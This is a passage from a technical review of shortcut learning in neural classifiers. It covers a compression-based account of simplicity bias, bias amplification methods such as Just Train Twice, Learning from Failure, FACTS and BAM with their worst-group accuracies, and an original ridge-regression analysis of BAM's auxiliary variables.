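The experiments of Barsbey and colleagues suggest that architecture also matters. On Colored MNIST, a convolutional network scored between 88.2% and 91.5% across its learning rates, while a fully connected network scored at most 76.1%. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which may help them learn the shapes of digits from few minority examples. The higher scores could come from this advantage, a weaker preference for colour, or both.

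### The amount of data

More data can change which rule is worth learning, even if the proportions of majority and minority examples stay the same. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by treating learning as data compression.

Imagine sending someone the labels of n images that they already have. You could first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the true label a probability q, encoding that label takes −log₂ q bits, so a more accurate rule makes the second part of the message shorter. The best rule p for this purpose minimises

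L(p) + n·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. The first term does not depend on the amount of data, and the second grows in proportion to it.

Suppose three rules are available. The shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, which adds 0.286 bits per label. The core rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time, adding 0.081 bits per label. A third rule takes 10,000 bits, because it relies on many small details of how and where the images were made, but predicts every label in the training distribution correctly.

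| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **386 bits** | 1,081 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 2,964 bits | **1,808 bits** | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 286,500 bits | 81,800 bits | **10,000 bits** |

At about 4,400 examples, the core rule's total code length falls below the shortcut's, because its greater accuracy now saves more bits than its longer description adds. At about 111,000 examples, the complex rule's total becomes the shortest. If the details that the complex rule uses change at test time, the extra data has made the model less reliable.

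This second switch can happen only if the unreliable cues add information. When the core feature determines the label, as in the redundant case, the core rule has D = 0, so no amount of data can justify a more complex rule. According to this theory, more data should then only help.

To apply the theory to networks, Marty and colleagues measure the description length L(p). They isolate a feature by shuffling the others, so that it alone predicts the label. They then train networks on larger and larger portions of the resulting data, and each network predicts the next portion. The description length is the total extra loss on these predictions compared with the final network's loss, so a rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The measure therefore already includes the network's preferences, and the theory uses it to predict which feature a network will use when several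 predict the label.

They tested these predictions on handwritten digits with two added cues, a colour and a small watermark along one edge. The watermark came from a bank of patterns that differed between environments (sources of data with their own correlations), and a larger bank made the watermark harder to learn. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit when they had more. In a separate experiment, networks relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark once the dataset was large enough.

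The switching points also moved as predicted. Networks stopped using colour with less data when it was noisier, and needed more data to start using the watermark when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all the settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The main discrepancy was that networks switched gradually, using both features for a while, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues attribute this to the theory covering only rules that use separate sets of features.

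These predictions assume that a trained network behaves like an optimal compressor, and no step of the argument derives this from gradient descent. The theory also leaves out training time, so it cannot represent a network that would eventually switch features but whose training ends too soon. Like the maximum-margin calculation, it predicts that dependence on the shortcut falls as the number of minority examples grows, even when their share of the data stays constant.

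### Pretraining and scale

Pretraining a network on other data before fine-tuning it for a task could make the core feature easier to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of the core rule, so it should need less new data to adopt that rule. In the example above, shortening the core rule's description from 1,000 bits to 300 would lower the first switching point from about 4,400 examples to about 970.

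By the same reasoning, pretraining can also do harm. If it also shortened the description of the complex rule from 10,000 bits to 3,000, the second switch would come at about 33,000 examples instead of 111,000. The effect depends on which features pretraining makes shorter to describe. In the dogs-and-cats experiment of Lim and colleagues, pretraining favoured the core feature.

Barsbey and colleagues tested whether the effect of the learning rate persists in a pretrained network. They fine-tuned an image network, a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, to predict gender from CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the shortcut. This reverses the usual CelebA task, so the accuracies are not comparable with those given earlier. As they varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% and was better at higher rates. The gain is small compared with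 those on artificial data. The experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because it has no matching network trained from random weights.

Their results for networks without pretraining also show that the apparent effect of network size depends on the learning rate. On Double MNIST, over the same range of learning rates, accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 95.6% for a ResNet-18 and from 42.0% to 95.7% for the larger ResNet-50. A comparison at a badly chosen learning rate would suggest that the larger network depends far more on the shortcut, while a comparison at the best rates would show almost no difference.

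Theory covers pretrained networks only when training changes just the last layer. The model is then linear in its trainable weights, so the maximum-margin theorem applies if those weights can separate the training examples. That theorem takes the features as given and cannot explain which ones pretraining produces. When fine-tuning changes the whole network, none of the feature-learning theorems applies, because they assume data with a particular structure and small networks that start from random weights.

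Language models are even further from the cases the theory covers. Li and colleagues note that large language models also exploit dataset-specific shortcuts, but their own experiments use small networks and coloured digits. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of learned numbers. Teney and colleagues wonder whether this step lets it represent complex functions despite a general preference for simple ones, but they leave the question open. Neither the game-theoretic model nor the compression theory has a proof for text generation, and neither group trained a language model to test its predictions.

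## How do bias amplification schemes work, and how well?

A bias amplification scheme uses the examples that a first model misclassifies as a proxy for the minority examples, and gives them extra weight in a second stage. Ideally, the first model would use only the shortcut and so misclassify exactly the minority examples. Ordinary training comes close to this only briefly, if at all, before the network learns the core feature or memorises the minority examples and stops misclassifying them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by stopping early, changing the loss, penalising large weights, and giving each training example its own adjustable variable.

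### Stopping early

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, rely only on when they stop training the first of two models. They train it in the ordinary way for T passes through the data and collect the examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on a dataset that contains each of these examples μ times and every other example once. T has to be large enough for the first model to learn the shortcut but too small for it to memorise the minority. On Waterbirds, the second model's worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 and fell on either side of that range.

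The error set was far from pure. These shares for Waterbirds follow from the figures that Liu and colleagues published:

| Group | Share of training images | Share of error set | Fraction of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1.2% | 19% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 3.8% | 27% | 38% |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 22% | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 73% | 1% | 0.1% |

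More than half the error set came from a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images were still useful, since worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set. When they instead swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images, and part of the method's benefit came from correcting the class imbalance.

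Keeping the error set fixed also mattered. Updating it from the second model's errors every 20 passes lowered worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, while updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. Liu and colleagues had no explanation for this and called for a theory of when and why the method works.

### Changing the loss

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the first network on generalised cross-entropy,

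(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, which for two classes is the logistic loss. The gradient of the new loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example counts for less when the network finds its label improbable.

With two classes, an example's weight in the gradient changes from 1 − p to p^q(1 − p). If q = 0.7, the weight of a minority example with p = 0.05 drops from 0.95 to 0.12. The weight of a majority example with p = 0.95 hardly changes, from 0.050 to 0.048.

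In the two-number model used earlier for gradient starvation, the minority stops the shortcut from growing when s = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With the new loss, the balance point moves to

s = log((1 − ρ)/ρ)/(1 − q).

For ρ = 0.05 and q = 0.7, s rises from 2.9 to 9.8. The gradient for the core feature at that point is about 0.0001 instead of 0.095, so the network could train for a very long time without learning it.

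At the start of training, however, every example has p = 0.5, so the factor p^q is the same for all of them. The loss exaggerates whichever feature the network learns first and does not favour the shortcut in itself. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary training on coloured digits failed when the digit was the label and colour the shortcut, but not when they swapped these roles. Such a scheme therefore works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature.

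The second network trains alongside the first and weights each example by ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D), where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second networks on that example. A minority example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while a majority example with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets 0.1.

Nam and colleagues also trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy to test whether the new loss was necessary. Minority examples made up 1% of the training data, and the shortcut was uncorrelated with the label in the test images. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is a type of image distortion.

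| Dataset | Ordinary training | Two networks, ordinary loss | Two networks, generalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |

Without amplification, the second network gained almost nothing. The first network trained without early stopping, so under the ordinary loss it partly learned the digits, which made its errors a poorer guide to the minority examples. This is good evidence that something must keep the first model biased, though it need not be a special loss.

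### Penalising large weights

Strong weight decay can also stop a network from fitting the minority. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) minimises the average cross-entropy plus τ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the length of the weight vector and τ is large. It samples the classes equally often, since the network might otherwise predict only the most common one.

The reasoning is that a network with limited capacity can learn only a simple rule. The earlier results on linear models are consistent with this, since keeping the weights small favours large-scale features over memorised examples.

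Yenamandra and colleagues choose τ without group labels. For each value, they take the network at its highest training accuracy and compute the variance, within each class, of the probability it assigns to the correct label. They keep the τ with the largest variance, because a model that uses only the shortcut should give the correct label a high probability on majority examples and a low one on minority examples.

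This method uses the amplified model to find groups of problem images and show them to a person, not to train a second model. Its results therefore measure how well amplification identifies the minority images. One test used NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different settings, arranged so that each of six classes had a 95% correlation with one setting. The test ranked the training images by the probability each model assigned to the correct label, lowest first. A ranking would have an average precision of 1 if every minority image came above every majority image.

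| First model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.14 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.13 |
| Squared loss with auxiliary variables | 0.22 |
| Training only the last layer | 0.25 |
| Strong weight decay | 0.31 |

Generalised cross-entropy did not help here, although it had made a large difference on coloured digits. The ordinary model had already fitted both groups almost equally well. Its training accuracy differed between them by only 0.1 points, compared with 23 points under strong weight decay. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether weight decay would beat stopping training early at the right time.

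Amplification made no difference to the final result on the easier benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, where FACTS did no better than Domino, an earlier method that groups the errors of an ordinary model. FACTS did better on this version of NICO++. On average, 62% of the top ten images in each of its best-matching groups came from the right minority group, compared with 27% for Domino. Some of that gain comes from a different way of grouping the images.

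### Giving each example its own variable

BAM, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the loss function alone and changes what goes into it. Each training example i gets an auxiliary variable b_i, a vector with one entry per class that starts at zero. For T passes through the data, gradient descent adjusts these variables and the network's parameters together to minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i) + λb_i, y_i),

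where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss and λ is the auxiliary coefficient. The network can lower the loss by learning a feature that many examples share. An auxiliary variable affects only its own example, so it can do nothing except memorise that example's label.

With two classes, we can treat b as a single number. An example's weight in the gradient is then 1/(1 + e^(m + λyb)), where m is still the network's own margin. Without the auxiliary term λyb, a minority example misclassified with a margin of −2.94 has a weight of 0.95. If the term has grown to 5, the weight is only 0.11, even though the network's own prediction is just as wrong. The example then contributes little to the gradient that would lead the network to learn the core feature or memorise the label. Majority examples are less affected, because the network fits them quickly and leaves little error for their auxiliary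 variables to remove.

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If λ is too large, the auxiliary variables could fit all the labels before the network learns anything, so Li and colleagues rely on choosing a suitable λ.

After the first stage, they discard the auxiliary variables and classify the training set with f alone. The examples that f gets wrong form the error set E. The second stage minimises

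μ Σ_(i in E) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ_(i not in E) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

by repeating each example in E μ times, as Just Train Twice does. However, BAM continues training the same network instead of starting a new one, which gave better results in their tests.

Li and colleagues also plotted the auxiliary variables that BAM learned on Waterbirds. After 20 passes, the variables were generally close to zero for majority examples, while minority examples tended to have larger positive values for the correct class and larger negative values for the other. The pattern held for every λ they tried from 0.5 to 100, and for first stages of 20, 50 and 100 passes. In a version of Waterbirds with equally common classes, the variables for the two groups moved further apart as training continued, so class imbalance cannot fully explain the difference.

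These plots support the idea that auxiliary variables do more of the fitting for minority examples. They are weaker evidence that the network itself comes to depend more on the shortcut, because any example the network is slow to fit would accumulate a large auxiliary variable. Li and colleagues leave the theory to future work. The existing proof about auxiliary variables concerns noisy labels rather than shortcuts, and it applies to networks close to their linearisation.

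### Worst-group accuracy

The next table compares the methods on four standard datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are the shortcut because they often appear in contradictions. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label for every training example. The BAM results and the rerun of Just Train Twice (JTT) come from Li and colleagues, and the other figures come from Liu and colleagues.

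| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | JTT, original | JTT, rerun | BAM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 89.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 68.1% | 71.2% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 69.9% |

BAM beats the rerun of JTT on every dataset, by 1.6 to 4.8 points. The difference on CivilComments is too small to mean much, since the standard deviations over three runs were 1.7 points for JTT and 2.7 for BAM. BAM scores below the original JTT result on MultiNLI. JTT also scores well above Group DRO on CivilComments in the rerun, so the figures for that dataset are probably not comparable between papers.

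It is also unclear how thoroughly Li and colleagues tuned JTT. They list only one or two passes as the first-stage lengths they tried, yet they report 60 passes as the best setting on Waterbirds.

BAM's advantage is much larger when the first stage runs too long. Li and colleagues varied its length on Waterbirds and measured the final worst-group accuracy:

| Auxiliary coefficient λ | 80 passes | 100 passes | 120 passes |
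|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

After 120 passes, the auxiliary variables add almost 20 points. But when Li and colleagues reported the best result for each λ, λ = 0 reached 87.1% and values between 0.5 and 100 reached 88.6% to 90.2%. Amplification therefore adds only 1.5 to 3 points on Waterbirds when the stopping time is well chosen, and most of its benefit there is protection against stopping too late.

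### Choosing the settings without group labels

Li and colleagues used validation data with group labels to select the models behind all the worst-group accuracies in these BAM tables. Liu and colleagues did the same for JTT and Learning from Failure. These methods don't need group labels on the training data, but somebody still has to know what the shortcut is and label some validation examples for it.

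When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. A small number of group labels can be enough, though. JTT still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. BAM reached 86.2% with about 60, which is consistent with its lower sensitivity to the length of the first stage. Li and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that needs no group labels.

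Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, explain why average validation accuracy is a poor guide for selecting models. If the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, a model that uses the shortcut scores well on both. In their Waterbirds run, majority accuracy also fell temporarily while minority accuracy was rising. This lowered average accuracy, so early stopping would have rejected the model during that period.

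The TAB method has no settings of its own to choose. It trains an ordinary model and records each example's loss after every pass through the data. Within each class, it divides the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories, then repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size. It then trains a new model on the balanced data. TAB does not amplify the first model's bias, but because it uses the whole loss history, the user does not have to choose when to check that model's errors.

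Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose every model by average validation accuracy and obtained these worst-group accuracies. Even-Odd is a Colored MNIST task of classifying digits as even or odd. For CelebA, they used 15% of the training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Learning from Failure | TAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.9% | 44.5% | 51.1% | 55.9% |
| CelebA | 34.8% | 37.8% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
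| Colored MNIST | 47.0% | 57.2% | 48.5% | 63.3% |
| Even-Odd | 56.0% | 79.3% | 3.0% | 81.9% |

JTT gave no improvement on Waterbirds, where it had gained 14 points with group labels. Learning from Failure collapsed on Even-Odd, and the choice of q was not the main cause, because the method averaged only 2.7% across all the values tried. TAB was best or tied for best throughout, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it still fell far below methods tuned with group labels. TAB's smaller clusters on Waterbirds contained only 41% of the minority examples, but repetition still raised the minority share of the training data from 5% to 66%.

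Later comparisons provide little evidence of how well the schemes work without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method, including those designed to work without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) copies JTT's figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from the 2021 paper. It reruns JTT on two other datasets, but tunes it on worst-group accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) adds a more realistic test on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, where JTT's worst-group accuracy was 60.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

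### Memorised and mislabelled examples

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, argue that the first model can memorise minority examples within a few passes through the data, even under a scheme meant to prevent it. They therefore train the first model only on synthetic images of each class. These come from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, with a guidance setting that exaggerates the features associated with the class. The first model then classifies the real images. In the two-stage version, a real image counts as a minority example if the first model misclassifies it and its loss is well above average.

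Ciranni and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks. The amplified model cannot memorise real minority images because it is never trained on them, but the diffusion model is. The approach assumes that the diffusion model will mostly generate majority images when the correlation is 95% or more.

Label noise is harder to avoid, because a good first model should misclassify mislabelled examples too. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, raise this objection to all methods that select examples by their errors or losses. Suppose a fraction η of the labels in both groups are wrong, and the first model uses only the shortcut. Its error set then consists of mislabelled majority examples, which make up (1 − ρ)η of the training data, and correctly labelled minority examples,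 which make up ρ(1 − η). With ρ = 0.05, the two shares are equal when 5% of the labels are wrong. If 20% are wrong, mislabelled examples make up 83% of the error set, and the second stage gives all of them extra weight.

Stronger amplification cannot solve this problem because the first model in the calculation already depends entirely on the shortcut. Jo and colleagues also consider noise that affects only minority groups. With two classes, a wrong label on a minority example agrees with the shortcut, so a model that uses only the shortcut predicts that label, and the example is left out of its error set. The second stage then trains on it like any majority example.

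## What do auxiliary variables do in a model simple enough to solve?

The per-example variables in BAM come from research on mislabelled data. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proved that these variables have the same effect as a penalty on the parameters when the network is close to its linearisation. For squared loss, this equivalence lets us calculate what the first stage of BAM does.

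### Auxiliary variables as a penalty

With two classes, each auxiliary variable b_i is a single number that starts at zero. Training minimises half the sum of (f(x_i) + λb_i − y_i)² over the examples. Assume that the kernel matrix K stays constant and that the network's output also starts at zero. Let r = y − f − λb be the vector of total errors. Under gradient flow with a learning rate of 1,

df/dt = Kr and db/dt = λr,

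so the total error follows

dr/dt = −(K + λ²I)r.

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, the error shrinks at the rate κ + λ² instead of κ. The network supplies a share κ/(κ + λ²) of the reduction, and the auxiliary variables supply the rest. The total error tends to zero, so the network's outputs on the training examples converge to

K(K + λ²I)⁻¹y.

This is the solution of ridge regression with the kernel K. For eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the network ends up fitting 91% and 50% of the label's two parts if λ² = 1, but only 50% and 9% if λ² = 10. A larger λ reduces the fit to both parts, and proportionally more for the slow part, which has the smaller eigenvalue.

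Hu and colleagues show that the match holds at every step of gradient descent. Each example's error moves the parameters along that example's gradient and changes b_i by a proportional amount. The auxiliary variables therefore record how far the parameters have moved, and the term λb_i pulls the parameters back exactly as a penalty of λ²/2 times their squared distance from initialisation would. In a pretrained network, this term would pull the parameters towards their pretrained values, whereas the weight decay in FACTS pulls them towards zero.

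At convergence λb_i = y_i − f(x_i), so the margin of example i is 1 − y_iλb_i, and the network misclassifies exactly the examples with y_iλb_i > 1. Li and colleagues found larger auxiliary variables on minority examples. In this setting, this is equivalent to the network having smaller margins on them.

### Wrong labels and minority examples

Hu and colleagues wanted the network to ignore some of its training labels. Suppose a share p of the labels is flipped at random. Leaving out terms that vanish as the dataset grows, they bound the error on correctly labelled test data by

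½(λ + C)√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + C′√p/((1 − 2p)λ),

where y contains the correct labels, n is the number of examples, and C and C′ are constants. Increasing λ reduces the damage from wrong labels but also makes the network fit the correct ones less closely. That cost is small if the correct labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training with early stopping reached 86.4% accuracy, and training to the end with auxiliary variables reached 87.8%. With 60% wrong, the accuracies were 79.1% and 82.6%. They point out that this network was probably not close to its linearisation, so their theorem does not explain the gain.

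This method treats a minority example much like a mislabelled one, because its label contradicts the pattern that the network fits fastest. But the minority label is correct, and the network needs that evidence to prefer the core feature. The guarantee does not rule out reliance on the shortcut, because it bounds average error, which is just ρ for a network that uses only the shortcut.

### An example with two features

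This example is an original calculation, not a published result. The input has two coordinates, the core feature y and the shortcut A·a, where A sets the shortcut's scale. A linear model is trained to convergence on squared loss with auxiliary variables.

The eigenvalues of K grow in proportion to n, so the useful measure of strength is τ = λ²/n. Ridge regression then gives the weights

w_c = [4ρ(1 − ρ)A² + τ]/D and w_s = (1 − 2ρ)Aτ/D,

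where D = 4ρ(1 − ρ)A² + (1 + A²)τ + τ².

With τ = 0, the shortcut weight is zero and the core weight is 1. The margin is w_c + A·w_s on the majority, which is always positive, and w_c − A·w_s on the minority. The minority margin is negative only if both of these hold:

- A²(1 − 2ρ) > 1
- τ > 4ρ(1 − ρ)A²/(A²(1 − 2ρ) − 1)

The error set then consists of exactly the minority examples. If the minority margin is positive, the error set is empty, and the second stage of BAM would have nothing to reweight.

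For A = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the threshold for τ is about 0.29. For A = 1, no value of λ works. The same condition on A applied earlier, at the start of ordinary training, where minority margins go negative only if the shortcut is sufficiently stronger than the core feature.

The next table gives the threshold for A = 2 and several minority shares. For comparison, it gives the time at which a model trained without auxiliary variables starts to classify the minority correctly. Times are for gradient flow on half the average squared error.

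| Minority share ρ | Smallest τ that works | Latest stopping time that works without auxiliary variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 14.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.7 |

A larger minority requires a stronger λ or an earlier stop. Above ρ = 0.375, neither works.

For a fixed τ, λ must grow with the square root of the number of training examples. At ρ = 0.05, the threshold corresponds to λ ≈ 17 for 1,000 examples and λ ≈ 171 for 100,000. Li and colleagues tuned λ over the same three values, 0.5, 5 and 50, on all four benchmarks. If this scaling also holds for real networks, those values produced much weaker amplification on the larger datasets.

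The example also shows why plots of auxiliary variables can mislead. With A = 1, ρ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the auxiliary term λb_i has size 0.83 on minority examples and 0.21 on majority ones, so a plot would separate the groups clearly even though the network classifies every example correctly. Selecting examples by their auxiliary variables instead of their errors would find the minority here, at least in data this free of noise.

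### A substitute for a stopping time

The first step of ordinary training from zero changes the core and shortcut weights in the ratio 1 to A(1 − 2ρ). With auxiliary variables, the final ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight is

w_s/w_c = A(1 − 2ρ) · τ/(τ + 4ρ(1 − ρ)A²).

As λ grows, this ratio approaches that of the first gradient step but never exceeds it. The same limit applies throughout training, not only at convergence. "Amplification" is therefore a slightly misleading name in this model, because auxiliary variables keep the model from shifting to the core feature but do not make it more dependent on the shortcut than it was at the start of ordinary training.

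For A = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the margin on minority examples develops as follows:

| τ | Time 1 | Time 3 | Time 10 | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Stopping at time 1 gives the right error set in every row. By time 10, only the two larger values of τ still give it, and they do so however long training continues. This resembles BAM's results on Waterbirds, where a larger λ made the length of the first stage matter less.

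The calculation does not explain why BAM still did a little better when the stopping time was well chosen. With only two features, the sign of every prediction depends on the ratio of the weights, and ordinary training passes through every ratio that auxiliary variables can produce. BAM's remaining advantage must therefore come from something the example leaves out, or from chance variation between runs.

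### How close is the match with more features?

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression with early-stopped gradient flow for any number of features. Let κ now be an eigenvalue of K/n. Ridge regression fits a fraction κ/(κ + τ) of the label along the corresponding eigenvector, and gradient flow stopped at time t fits 1 − e^(−κt). No choice of t makes these fractions equal for all κ, but t = 1/τ brings them fairly close. In the two-feature example, t = 1/τ converts the threshold of 0.29 to a stopping time of 3.4, while the exact stopping time is 2.9.

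With this matching, Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow's expected squared error in the estimated weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. The factor is at most 1.22 if both methods use their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction. However, *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that in high dimensions, the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient in cases where the best early stopping is not.

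These comparisons measure how well a model estimates the true weights, but a bias-amplified model has a different purpose, for which the shape of the two curves matters more. Stopping at t = 0.3 with eigenvalues of 10 and 1 fits 95% of the fast part and 26% of the slow part. A ridge penalty that also fits 26% of the slow part fits only 78% of the fast one. Early stopping separates fast from slow features more sharply because it is equivalent to a penalty of κ/(e^(κt) − 1) along each eigenvector, and this penalty almost vanishes when the eigenvalue κ is large. If the shortcut is fast and the core feature slow, this should slightly favour a well-timed stop over auxiliary variables, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found.

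*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* suggests combining both kinds of control in future work, by training several models with different ridge penalties or stopping times and using their differences to decide which minority examples need more weight. In the two-feature example, models with τ = 0 and τ = 2 would disagree on exactly the minority. But the covariance that Bombari and Mondelli use to measure dependence would be a poor guide to choosing τ, because in this example it peaks at τ ≈ 0.87 while the shortcut's relative weight keeps rising as τ increases.

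### Logistic loss

Classification networks usually train on logistic loss, for which auxiliary variables are no longer equivalent to a penalty. A penalised model settles at finite weights, but with auxiliary variables the training loss can always fall further, so the weights and the variables both keep growing.

Each auxiliary variable acts as the weight on an extra feature, of size λ, that only its own example has. The enlarged model is therefore still linear, and the maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives its final direction. Training approaches the direction of the (w, b) that minimises ‖w‖² + ‖b‖² subject to every example having a total margin, including the auxiliary term, of at least 1.

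In the two-feature example, this solution has exactly the ridge weights given above. Every network margin is below 1 under the ridge solution, and the auxiliary variables make up the difference. So the threshold for τ is the same after unlimited training. The auxiliary variables now grow roughly as log t, and faster on the minority than on the majority. This agrees with Li and colleagues' plots, in which the groups moved further apart during training. But convergence to the final direction can be as slow as 1/log t, and the calculation does not give the error set at a realistic stopping time.

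General theory about early stopping under logistic loss is too loose to fill that gap. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent after t steps, with learning rate η, to a model trained with a squared-length penalty of strength 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart. In the two-feature example with A = 2, the model fails on the minority when its weight vector is more than 27 degrees from the core feature, and the first gradient step is at 61 degrees. The 45-degree bound therefore allows one of the two models to fail on the minority while the other succeeds.

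When the data are separable, both paths eventually turn towards the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them shrinks to zero, but the distance between them can still grow without limit. Wu and colleagues construct a dataset of two examples where this happens no matter which penalty strength is paired with each step.

### Memorised examples and changing features

An overparameterised network can memorise examples without auxiliary variables, but the two-feature model cannot. To add this ability to the model, suppose each example also contains noise of squared length q in a direction that no other example shares. This adds q to every diagonal entry of K. Together, the noise and the auxiliary variable then fit whatever the shared features do not, contributing in the ratio q to λ².

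Let ν = q/n. The model misclassifies the minority training examples only if ν < A²(1 − 2ρ) − 1 and

τ + ν > [4ρ(1 − ρ)A² + 2(1 − ρ)νA²]/(A²(1 − 2ρ) − 1 − ν).

With A = 2, ρ = 0.05 and ν = 0.1, the threshold for τ rises from 0.29 to 0.51, and the latest useful stopping time without auxiliary variables drops from 2.9 to 1.8. If ν is 2.6 or more, even the first gradient step fits every training example, and neither method can produce an error set. A new minority example would still be misclassified in some of these cases, because memorising noise in the training examples does not help classify it. An empty error set therefore does not prove that the first model has learned the core feature.

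Real noise directions overlap, and a random sample will not match the expected group proportions exactly. Both effects make the thresholds less sharp, so some minority examples would enter the error set before others, and some majority examples might enter it too.

More seriously, the model keeps K fixed. The core feature in this example is one of the input coordinates, available from the first step, and auxiliary variables only limit how much weight it gets. In the XOR results, the network has to build a detector for the core feature, and once it has learned the shortcut, about half the remaining gradient for building the detector comes from minority examples. If auxiliary variables fit those examples first, the network might build the detector much later or not at all, which would be a larger effect than in the fixed-kernel calculation. No one has proved this for any network that learns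 its own features.

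## When does the amplified model misclassify exactly the minority group?

In the two-feature example, the first model misclassifies either exactly the minority or nothing at all. On real data the match is only partial, and two numbers describe it. The recall of an error set is the fraction of minority examples that it contains, and its precision is the fraction of its members that belong to the minority. If the first model misclassifies a fraction e_min of the minority and e_maj of the majority, the recall is e_min and the precision is

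ρ·e_min / (ρ·e_min + (1 − ρ)·e_maj).

High precision is hard to achieve when the minority is small. With ρ = 0.05 and 90% recall, a majority error rate of 5% gives a precision of only 49%. Raising precision to 90% requires a majority error rate of about 0.5%. The error set that Just Train Twice found on Waterbirds had a recall of about 50% and a precision of 46%.

### Exchanging the core feature and the shortcut

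The first stage sees only inputs and labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that these alone cannot determine which feature is the core one. Their example merges data from two equally large environments. The inputs are coloured digits, and two different processes could have produced them:

- In the shape version, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while its colour matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
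- In the colour version, the colour matches 85% of the time in both environments, while the shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

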